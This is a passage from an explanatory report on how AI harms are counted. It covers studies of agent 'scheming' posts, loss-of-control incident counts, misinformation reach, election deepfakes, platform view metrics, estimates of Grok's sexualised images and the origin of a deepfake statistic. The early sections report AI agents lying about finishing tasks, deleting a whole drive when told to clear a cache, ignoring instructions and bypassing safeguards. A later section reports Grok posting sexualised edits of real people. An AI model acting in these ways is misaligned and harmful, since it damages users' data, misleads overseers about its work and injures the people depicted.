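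The journalist Bordoloi, writing for the Indian site Sify, criticised both the study and its coverage. He objected that the sample was skewed because people post unusual conversations, and that the word "scheming" implies human intent. But he also divided the 698 incidents by the 183,420 screened posts, got 0.39%, and concluded that AI systems do not scheme the other 99.61% of the time. That doesn't follow, because the denominator is posts on X, not uses of AI. The percentage is low mostly because the first screening deliberately let through anything borderline.

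Bordoloi suggested studying a random sample of about 100 users' conversations instead. Random sampling would remove the bias towards striking cases, but the sample would have to be much larger. If one conversation in 10,000 involved scheming and each user had 200 conversations, researchers could expect to find only two cases among 100 users.

His objection to the word "scheming" is harder to dismiss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the line between pursuing a different goal and being bad at following instructions is blurred, and that misunderstanding may better explain several of the most harmful cases. An agent that deletes a whole drive when told to clear a cache has done damage whether it misunderstood the instruction or pursued a different goal. A count of such failures may therefore be a reasonable measure of how unreliable agents are, but little evidence of scheming in the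 strict sense.

### How the study became an AI incident

AIM also turned the coverage into an entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, which it labelled an incident, not a hazard. All 15 articles listed under the entry were about the same study, but the software classed only 14 as describing an incident. It classed the other as describing a hazard, on the grounds that nobody had reported direct harm.

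In August 2026, after the same think tank released new figures, AIM added another incident, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The think tank's two counts of posts had therefore added two incidents to AIM's total. The automated explanation for the new entry's label cites injury to people through cyberattacks, but the researchers had said that most of their cases caused no significant harm.

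The AIID holds few of the original cases, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues interpret as under-representation. Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 has 109 entries, about a third of the number the study found on X in 32 days. Some of the gap certainly exists because the AIID depends on news and volunteers. But its entries must also involve harm or near harm, and an agent that lies about finishing a task may cause neither.

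### The "record" of July 2026

The think tank has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's total. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* put the figure at 306, up 93.67%, which implies 158 in June.

The study had already found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, an average of 10.0 a day. July may still have been the highest calendar month, but its daily average was about the same, at 9.9. If the earlier growth of 47% a month had continued, July would have had about 2,000 incidents. If the observatory's methods stayed roughly the same, the count had stopped growing, and a dip in June made July look like a surge.

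This makes the fivefold rise look more like a jump in early 2026 than the start of steady exponential growth. It doesn't show that agents had stopped getting worse, because users may have grown tired of posting familiar failures.

The severity of the cases may be more informative. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the observatory rated a growing proportion of incidents as more severe because of the degree of deception or misalignment. A surge in media attention would have made the average reported case milder, so this is some evidence that agents' behaviour got worse. However, users may also have given agents harder tasks and more access. Most of the posts in 2026 came from software developers describing their work, so even the severity ratings are weak evidence of how AI behaves with everyone else.

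## From views and shares to effects on people

The posts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected on X reported failures that had happened elsewhere. But when a fake video or a false story goes viral, the post itself may do the harm. People often judge how much harm it does by its views and shares, so a fake with ten million views seems ten times as harmful as one with a million.

Before a fake can do harm by misleading someone, it has to appear on their screen, and they have to pay attention to it instead of scrolling past. They then have to believe it, or at least become less sure of something true. Unless the false belief is itself the harm, they must also make a worse choice than they otherwise would have, such as refusing a useful vaccine. View counts measure only the first step, and imperfectly, because one person can generate many views and platforms define views differently.

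Suppose a deepfake of a politician gets 10 million views from 4 million people. A quarter of these people watch enough to follow it, a tenth of those believe it, and one in 20 believers changes their vote. The deepfake then changes 5,000 votes, or one for every 2,000 views. These fractions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for most posts. If some viewers recognise the fake and turn against the campaign behind it, the net effect could even be negative.

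It is simpler to combine all the steps after the first into an average effect per person reached. The total for a set of items is then:

Total effect = sum over items of (people reached × average effect per person reached)

Shares don't appear in the formula because they matter mainly by increasing the number of people reached. The table applies the formula to two invented items.

| | Shocking fake video | Misleading news headline |
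|---|---|---|
| Shares | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| People reached | 2 million | 40 million |
| Average effect per person reached | 1 in 200 changes their mind | 1 in 1,000 changes their mind |
| People who change their minds | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The fake has ten times as many shares and is five times as persuasive, but the headline changes four times as many minds.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

Allen, Watts and Rand, researchers at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, applied this formula to COVID-19 vaccines in a 2024 paper in the journal *Science*. They measured persuasion with randomised experiments and reach with data from Facebook.

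VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the two experiments. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Before and after seeing the post, they said how willing they were to get vaccinated. Seeing a single piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, though some pieces had much larger effects than others.

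The second experiment used the same procedure with 10,122 Americans and 90 widely shared articles about vaccines. Other people rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility, familiarity and political slant. The only quality that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. Once the researchers took this into account, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

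They could therefore predict the effects of headlines they hadn't tested. They used crowd ratings and language-processing software to do this for 13,206 popular links about the vaccine from the first three months of 2021, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). They then weighted each link's predicted effect by its views and added up the results.

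The links had 2.7 billion views, of which 8.7 million, or 0.3%, went to links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, while unflagged links that raised doubts about the vaccine lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Flagged links lowered intentions more per view, but far fewer people saw them. One Chicago Tribune headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined.

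The smaller estimate is easy to check roughly. Facebook had about 233 million US users, so 8.7 million views come to 0.037 views per user. Multiplying that by 1.5 points gives 0.056 points, close to the published figure.

The larger estimate is less certain. Survey participants have to look at the headline, while Facebook users can scroll past it. The survey also measured intentions immediately, before the effect could fade. Weighting by views assumes that the tenth alarming headline affects a person as much as the first. For these reasons, the estimate of 2.28 points is probably too high. On the other hand, the data covered only links, so they left out any effect of videos, photos and text posts.

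The first two problems affect flagged and unflagged links alike, so they mostly cancel out of the 46-to-1 ratio. Hardly anyone saw ten flagged links, so the third problem doesn't cancel out, and the true ratio may be somewhat lower. The 46-to-1 figure would have to be wrong by a very large factor to reverse the conclusion.

Fact-checking may still have been useful despite this ratio. Facebook showed flagged posts to fewer people, which may partly explain their low reach. Without flagging, the false stories might have done much more damage.

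The researchers also estimated that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the unflagged sceptical content. Since 2.28% of 233 million is 5.3 million people, this assumes that a little over half of those whose intentions changed would have acted differently. That seems plausible, but the experiments did not check whether participants got vaccinated.

Researchers disagree about whether the Tribune story was misinformation. The Pulitzer Center reports that a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association used the story as a prime example of misinformation, while the political scientist Brendan Nyhan thinks the label isn't useful for a factual story. The formula works either way, because it requires only an estimate of the story's effect and a judgement that fewer vaccinations were a bad outcome.

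Researchers can also measure effects in people's actual feeds. In *Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale*, Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2022) evaluated about $40 million of advertising for COVID-19 vaccines through 819 randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram. This method avoids forcing people to pay attention, but it suits health campaigns better than harmful content, which researchers can't ethically show to millions of people.

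### A small audience for most false content

A million views can come from a million people who each saw one post, or from 10,000 people who each saw a hundred. False and extremist content is often closer to the second case. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed research on who sees this content and found that most people see little of it, while a small minority see a great deal. People in that minority usually hold extreme views already and often go looking for the content.

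Around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 70% of exposures to posts from Russian influence accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. If the average across all users were ten such posts, the top 1% would have averaged 700 each, the next 9% about 31, and the remaining 90% about 0.2. On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020.

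This affects both halves of the formula. The number of people reached is much smaller than the number of views, and the average effect on them is probably small, because somebody who already believes a false claim can't be converted to it. But a few of these people may be moving towards violence, so the most serious harm could also occur in this group. Budak and colleagues therefore want to hold platforms accountable for what their heaviest consumers of such content see, and want researchers to study that group.

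In 2020 the New York Times reported that a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden had more than 17 million views on social media. Even larger counts can be a small share of what people see on a platform. The 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the US in one quarter of 2023 had 776 million views in total, which was 0.04% of all views of content on Facebook in the country that quarter. Russian trolls' posts reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

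Shares and likes measure exposure less well than views do, because people share in public but read mostly in private. Budak and colleagues cite a study in which fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Looking only at widely shared links would therefore overstate fake news sites' share of clicks almost threefold. Allen, Watts and Rand's data similarly covered only links with more than 100 public shares. If the same pattern held for vaccines, their data overstated the reach of outright falsehoods, which would strengthen their conclusion.

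The evidence has gaps. Most of these studies classify whole websites instead of individual articles, and few can measure what people view inside mobile apps. Nearly all are about the US or Western Europe. Allen and Rand wrote in Scientific American that academics were vigorously debating how large the misinformation problem is, and some researchers think the public underestimates it.

### AI-made posts that users flagged on X

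AI-made misinformation gets more engagement than other misinformation on X, but it may be less convincing. The evidence comes from Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections to misleading posts. X displays a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts that had received helpful notes between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to classify the notes, which identified 6,024 of the posts, or 7.3%, as AI-made. These posts had 40% more views and 48% more likes, on average, than the other misleading posts. When the researchers adjusted for topic, the poster's followers and other differences, the gaps shrank to 12% and 19%.

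The model also rated how believable each post was, and it gave the lowest rating to 77% of the AI-made posts but 62% of the others. If posts with the lowest rating deceive nobody and all posts within each group get the same number of views, the average AI-made post would get about 16% fewer views from people it could deceive than the average other post (1.40 × 23.2 / 38.5 = 0.84), despite getting 40% more views overall. Across all the posts, those the model rated as more believable tended to get fewer likes, so a ranking by likes would favour the fakes least likely to fool anyone.

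These ratings should be treated with some caution. Human coders mostly agreed with the model when they compared pairs of posts, but the model had been told that every post was misleading, and a fake looks less convincing to someone who already knows it is fake.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers a larger set of notes, which runs to January 2026 and includes notes that never got enough support to appear. AI-made content made up 16% of the cases involving images and 13% of those involving videos. Real pictures and footage with a false description were far more common, at 60% and 76%. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among the top 1% of posts by engagement as among all flagged images, and AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common. But likes made up a larger share of the engagement with AI-made content than with falsely described content,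 and replies and reposts a smaller share. Someone may like an AI-made picture because it fooled them, or only because they found it funny.

Both datasets omit fakes that nobody recognised, which are presumably among the most convincing, and fakes that reached too few people for a contributor to notice them. The flagged posts are therefore likely to be more popular and less believable than AI-made misinformation in general.

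The selection may also differ between AI-made and other posts. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-made videos typically received their first note after 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for falsely described ones. If more people have to see a fake before somebody recognises it as AI-made, flagged fakes will be unusually popular, and part of their apparent virality will come from how they were selected. Once a video was flagged, contributors were also more likely to reach agreement if it was AI-made (36% against 30%). A dataset limited to posts with helpful notes, like that of Drolsbach and colleagues, would therefore overstate the share of misleading videos that are AI-made.

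The trend has the same problem. Notes about AI-made content increased after new image and video generators were released, which suggests that the supply of fakes grew. But contributors have also begun to ask chatbots such as Grok whether a picture is real and to cite the answers as evidence, so their ability to spot fakes, or their confidence that they can, may also have changed.

### Deepfakes in the elections of 2024

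In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024, collected by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a voice clone to talk to voters. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found a similar pattern. It reports that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate, to limit reputational and legal risks.

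Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the other 39 fakes would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cite the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, which found that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut real footage, were seven times as common as AI-made content in the misinformation it counted about the US election. They think political misinformation mostly succeeds with people who already agree with it, so additional fakes compete for the same audience and change few minds.

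Their argument about the audience fits the evidence on concentrated exposure, but the 78 cases can't establish that the effect was small. Journalists compiled the list, so it has the same gaps as other news-based counts, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many entries may be missing. A single fake could matter a great deal if enough people saw it. The cost comparison is also for a single item. At $300 each, 10,000 slightly different fakes would cost $3 million to make by hand, while AI could produce them for very little.

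Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, instead argue from research on political persuasion. A review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had no average effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections, and nine further experiments found the same. In another study, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and found no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates, among other outcomes.

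If ordinary political advertising barely changes votes, an AI-made version would have to be much more persuasive, or reach far more people, to decide an election. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of disaster, but the evidence is indirect. These experiments tested ordinary campaigning, and a realistic fake video of a candidate confessing to a crime might affect voters quite differently.

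### The US midterms of November 2026

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. In early October, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) reported that many of the ads did not disclose the use of AI. Later counts were higher. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026) cites the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, for a figure of 220 ads worth over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the increase in spending since 2024 at more than 3,000-fold.

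Spending is a rough measure of reach, since campaigns pay for people to see their advertisements, but it does not measure persuasion. The Wesleyan researchers said their total was almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. The growth rate is enormous in large part because the starting figure was tiny. The $187 million total is a little over 1% of the more than $15 billion that Simon and Altay report for the whole 2024 election cycle.

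Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the advertisements, and the Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most often, won his Senate race in Texas. From these results, news coverage concluded that the advertisements had not swayed voters, in articles such as Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026).

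The results make a large effect in the Republicans' favour less likely, but they can't rule out a moderate one. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes. Campaigns also tend to attack the opponents they fear most, so the most heavily deepfaked candidates may already have been strong. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements, ideally in a campaign that chose at random where to show them.

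Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still list AI's effectiveness among the fundamental open questions. Babwah Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, also wrote that AI caused no catastrophe in 2024 but that researchers lacked the data to tell how much influence it had. They called for campaigns to disclose more about their advertisements.

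Outcomes other than votes also matter. Experts told CNA that the real damage may have been deeper divisions and a loss of trust. Before the election, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported fears that voters would start to doubt real footage. Politicians can exploit that doubt by dismissing embarrassing recordings as AI-made, which researchers call the liar's dividend. A clearly labelled fake that deceives nobody could still add to the doubt by reminding people how good fakes have become. Researchers can apply the formula to such harms by measuring trust instead of votes, but a count of views would not show whether trust had fallen.

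### Small effects, and harm without deception

A small average effect can matter when an item reaches many people. If AI-made advertisements reached 10 million voters and changed the votes of one in 1,000, they would change 10,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. Many experiments are too small to detect an effect of that size. Simon and Altay cite one that was large enough, in which an eight-month online campaign aimed at 2 million voters had small but real effects on turnout. The effects of opposing campaigns often cancel out, but those of AI-made advertisements may have done so less in 2026, when nine in ten came from one side.

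Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. Four of WIRED's 78 cases were financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians. Suppose one viewer in 100,000 falls for such a scam and loses $20,000. The average loss is 20 cents per viewer, but out of a million viewers, ten people would lose a total of $200,000.

Sexual deepfakes harm the person pictured even if every viewer knows they are fake, because that person suffers humiliation, fear and a loss of control over their own image. Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that AI has done much to worsen political misinformation, name non-consensual images as one of AI's real dangers.

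Fake nudes harm the people they depict rather than the people who see them. A fake that 30 classmates pass around may do a teenager more harm than one with a million views does to a film star, and a blackmailer can frighten a victim with an image that nobody else has seen. Views can make the harm worse, but counting victims is a much better starting point than counting views. Most victims will never appear in a platform's engagement figures, so researchers can use surveys to ask people whether they have been targeted.

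## What platforms reveal about their own numbers

Anyone who wants to know how many people saw a harmful post usually has to rely on the platform that hosted it. The platform decides what counts as a view, can change the definition at any time, and controls who may examine the underlying data.

### What counts as a view

Platforms have traditionally counted an impression when a post or thumbnail appears on a screen, a view when somebody opens or watches it, and an interaction when somebody responds, for example with a like, share or reply. Recent changes have made the distinction between impressions and views less clear.

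YouTube used to count a view of a Short, a brief vertical video, only after somebody had watched for a few seconds. Since 31 March 2025 it has counted every start and every replay. Creator Handbook's *YouTube is changing how it's counting Shorts views* noted that TikTok and Instagram Reels already did this. In August 2026, YouTube (2026) extended the rule to all its formats. A long video now gets a view from the first frame, even if it starts playing by itself on the home page or because a user's cursor is hovering over the thumbnail.

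YouTube kept the stricter measure and calls it an "engaged view". The viewer has to click on the video or watch past the first seconds. YouTube still uses engaged views for most of its analytics and for deciding which videos earn money. Channel owners can look up their engaged views, but the public count uses the looser measure, so the person who posted a misleading video may have better data on its audience than a researcher.

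Meta made a similar change, described in *Introducing Views to simplify content distribution metrics* (2024), by making "views" the main measure on Facebook. This measure counts the times a video played or a photo or text post was on screen, including repeat views by the same person. A year later, as Lin had announced in *Page Insights API Updates* (2025), Meta withdrew "impressions" from the interface that outside software uses to read a page's statistics. The analytics vendor Fanpage Karma compared more than 10,000 posts in *More Appearance than Reality?* and found that views were significantly higher than the old impressions. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* uses yet another definition of views, with a minimum on-screen size, so Meta can report two different view counts for the same post.

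A redefinition can create a false trend. Suppose that every month for three years, a channel's misleading Shorts play a million times, and people watch 400,000 of those plays past the first few seconds.

| Year | Plays started | Plays watched past the first seconds | Published views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 million | 4.8 million | 4.8 million |
| 2025 | 12 million | 4.8 million | 10.2 million |
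| 2026 | 12 million | 4.8 million | 12 million |

Published views more than double in 2025. They rise by another 18% in 2026 because the old rule still applied in the first three months of 2025. An analyst who knew about the change might dismiss the first rise but still take the second as real growth. Comparing April to December 2025 with the same months of 2026 would solve this for individual videos, but not for whole channels, because YouTube began adding views of image posts to channel totals in April 2026.

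When a platform changes how it counts views, the resulting break in the data also appears in monitoring software that uses those counts. Brandwatch's *YouTube Changes to Views Counts on Shorts* warned customers that YouTube's change would affect the view counts in Brandwatch's tool.

Some published figures for reach count potential audiences rather than views. *Deepfake Statistics 2026* (Khalil, 2025) cites a dataset by the company Resemble AI that gives deepfake attacks in the first half of 2026 a "potential media reach" of 292.8 billion, about 36 times the world's population. Potential reach is the theoretical audience of the outlets and accounts that carried a report, whether or not anybody read it.

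### Bots, deleted posts and changing feeds

Even with a fixed definition, an engagement total can include activity by automated accounts. In 2022 Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its daily users, which Elon Musk disputed while he was buying the company. But a small share of accounts can produce a large share of activity. If 5% of accounts are bots and each produces 20 times as many likes as the average person, bots produce just over half of all likes.

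Deletions, by contrast, make totals too low. In *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact reported finding dozens of misleading videos about invented government plans, such as night-time curfews. It couldn't reliably estimate their total reach because the accounts kept disappearing, but four Facebook pages and four TikTok accounts alone had more than 8.4 million views. A researcher who collects posts months later will miss much of such a campaign, and the most harmful posts may be the most likely to have been deleted.

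Platforms also change how they rank posts, sometimes in the middle of a study. Around the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, some users got a chronological feed for three months while others kept the usual algorithm. The results, published in *Science* in 2023, showed that the chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources but had no significant effect on political attitudes.

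In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm during the experiment to reduce misinformation around the election. Users who kept the algorithmic feed therefore saw a version with unusually little misinformation. Because Meta assigned users at random, the comparison is still informative about those months. But it is much weaker evidence of how the ordinary algorithm compares with a chronological feed, which is what many readers took it to show.

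### Who gets to see the data

Outsiders have lost much of the access that let them check platforms' numbers. Until August 2024, journalists and researchers could use CrowdTangle, a Meta tool, to search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see how many interactions each received. Meta then closed it and directed researchers to its Content Library. The library has fuller data on views, but Meta restricts it to approved researchers at universities and non-profit organisations, which excludes most newsrooms. TikTok's research interface has similar eligibility rules and a daily limit on how much data a researcher can retrieve.

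Until 2023, X let academics collect millions of posts a month for free. After it ended free access, its largest packages cost $42,000 a month or more. X still publishes its Community Notes data for free, which is probably one reason so much research on AI-made misinformation on X starts with posts that users have flagged.

Researchers can't always rely on the data platforms give them. Through Social Science One, an academic partnership, Facebook gave researchers a large dataset on the links its users saw and shared. In September 2021 the company admitted that the data had left out the users whose political leanings it could not identify, about half of its US users. People with no detectable leaning probably see and share less political content, so studies based on the data could have made American users look more politically engaged than they were.

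Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed the error when he compared the dataset with a report Facebook had published about its most widely viewed posts. He could do so only because two sources covered the same activity, and most platform data has no second source.

The European Union's Digital Services Act was meant to make researchers less dependent on the companies' goodwill. Its Article 40 gives researchers two rights of access to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profit organisations, can get publicly accessible data without undue delay. Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can also request non-public data, such as how many people a post reached or which posts moderators removed. The detailed rules for requesting non-public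 data took effect in October 2025.

Both rights apply only to research on systemic risks in the EU. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and minors, so sexual deepfakes clearly qualify. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request for non-public data if it doesn't have the data or if handing them over would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem.

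The European Commission began to enforce the right to public data in late 2025. In October it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The Grok scandal followed weeks later. Marsh then complained in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked his organisation, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, from researching such images, and he called on the Commission to do more.

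### How outsiders counted Grok's images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and the chatbot's public account posted the results. X could have counted the images exactly, but outsiders had to estimate the number from samples. Two of these estimates came with enough detail about their methods to be checked.

The first step was to count all the images Grok had posted. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used figures from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit organisation, used a total of about 4.6 million images for a period that began two days earlier.

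The second step was to find the share that was sexualised. Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to identify pictures of women and the other to classify them as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was 41%. The CCDH used a language model to classify a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised.

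The last step was multiplication:

- The New York Times: 4.4 million × 0.41 = 1.8 million sexualised images of women
- CCDH: 4.62 million × 0.65 = 3.0 million sexualised images of women, men and children

The difference comes partly from whom they counted. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the research group AI Forensics, examined another 20,000 of Grok's images, from 25 December to 1 January. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of these people were women. Women in minimal attire therefore appeared in about 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41%, though the samples come mostly from different days.

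Sampling error adds very little uncertainty to the CCDH's larger figure. With a random sample of 20,000, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, which gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million. Mistakes by the language model add much more. Red Hot Cyber reports that the model scored 95% on F1, which combines the share of flagged images that were correct with the share of true cases it found. The true total would be about 2.7 million if all the model's mistakes were false alarms, and about 3.3 million if they were all misses.

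The estimate for children is less precise. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, checked them by hand, and scaled the count up to 23,338. Each image in the sample therefore represents about 231 on X, and chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converted the estimate into one image of a child every 41 seconds, which sounds like a direct measurement, but the range corresponds to one every 34 to 50 seconds.

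Those images also show how quickly the evidence disappears. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still up on 15 January. Someone who started collecting that day would have missed most of those posts, although the image files from some removed posts were still available through direct links.

The definition adds more uncertainty than any of these errors. The CCDH counted a picture as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. If a woman asked Grok to edit her own photo to put her in a bikini, the result would count the same as a picture of a victim of abuse, so the estimate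 of 3.0 million covers sexualised images whether or not they were consensual.

Other estimates from those weeks differ by a factor of roughly 100. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a conservative figure of about one image a minute, or 60 an hour, from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content. Booth cited 6,700 an hour without saying how it was calculated.

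| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images in the posts it observed | about 60 |
| Cited by Booth | Not given | Sexualised images | 6,700 |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | about 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | about 11,400 |

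The highest rate is 190 times the lowest, which comes from Copyleaks. Copyleaks looked at only part of the stream, at the start of the surge, and tried to count only non-consensual images. The other three rates are within a factor of two of one another, which is good agreement for estimates of this kind.

None of these estimates measures the number of victims. Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak, about 11 per person, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio on X. The estimates also leave out images that users made privately in Grok's app and on its website. X restricted its public bot on 8 January and again the following week, but Conger and colleagues found that the app and website still allowed sexual images. The number of public images fell sharply, but some users may have moved to the app.

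### Where the 8 million deepfakes came from

Forecasts are the source of both figures in one of the most repeated statistics about AI harm, that the number of deepfakes shared online rose from 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025.

DeepMedia, a company that develops tools to detect deepfakes, estimated that about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes would be shared on social media in 2023. The estimate appeared in a Reuters article from May that year, reprinted as The Star's *Elections colliding with AI boom* (2023). The article gives no method for the estimate, which was published with more than half the year left. Astro Awani later reported that at least 500,000 "were shared", and the research paper *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) also cites the figure as the number shared in 2023.

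The second figure appeared in the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, which referred to "a projected eight million" for 2025 without giving a source or method. Biometric Update covered the publication in February 2025 in *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’*. A briefing for the European Parliament, *Children and deepfakes*, repeated the projection.

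A year later, the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* stated that 8 million deepfakes "are estimated to have been shared" in 2025, and Cyprus Mail's *Britain to work with Microsoft to build deepfake detection system* (2026) attributed the number to "government figures". Another 2026 UK government case study dropped the word "estimated" and stated that around 8 million were shared. It presented a projection as fact, although apparently no one had counted deepfakes in the meantime.

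The 8 million figure most likely came from simple arithmetic. Proofly's *The Emerging Threat Landscape*, a paper by another company that sells detection tools, notes that the figure is consistent with deepfakes doubling every six months. Four doublings turn 500,000 into 8 million. If somebody produced the number this way, the sixteenfold rise was an assumption and can't be evidence that deepfakes are spreading.

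In December 2025, a deepfake researcher writing in Fortune (2025) wrongly credited the figure to the cybersecurity firm DeepStrike and added that annual growth was nearing 900%. Growth of 900% is a tenfold rise each year, which would have produced 50 million deepfakes in 2025. Khalil, who works at DeepStrike, has since corrected both points on the firm's page. He names the UK government as the source and notes that the two figures imply roughly fourfold growth a year.

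The meaning of "deepfake" also changed. DeepMedia's forecast covered only video and voice, while the UK government also includes images, which are much easier to produce in bulk. Grok alone posted an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, nearly a quarter of the supposed worldwide total of 8 million for all of 2025. If images count, that total could easily be far too low.

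## Correcting counts for usage and for missed cases

Analysts can try to correct a raw count of AI harms in two ways, using the identity C = E × h × p. They can divide the count by exposure (E), which separates more dangerous systems from more widely used ones. They can also estimate the reporting propensity (p) and scale the count up to include the cases it missed. Researchers have recently begun to try the first correction on AI. The second is routine in ecology and epidemiology, but AI researchers have hardly tried it.

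### A question with a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts start with a "monitoring question" that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. For example, "Are deepfake scams getting worse?" becomes "Among US residents exposed to online investment scams involving deepfakes, how many lose money per calendar year?" To write such a question, the analyst has to decide what counts as exposure before looking for numbers. Analysts can ask several valid questions about the same harm, some about victims and others about systems or conversations, and the answers may differ.

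The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

- Tier 1: a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
- Tier 2: an estimate that combines several partial sources. Incident databases supply a minimum.
- Tier 3: a plausible range from experts.
- Tier 4: no estimate, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

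The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. Finally, the analyst combines the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per unit of exposure, which gives four possible trajectories.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the analyst can't determine one of the trends, or if one is nearly flat, the question is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a finding because it identifies data that somebody should collect.

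The label "mitigating" describes a falling rate, so it can apply to a harm whose total is growing quickly. Mengesha and colleagues warn about this, but a minister who heard that chatbot-related self-harm was "mitigating" would probably not guess that the estimated number of harmful responses had risen by two-thirds.

### Chatbots and self-harm

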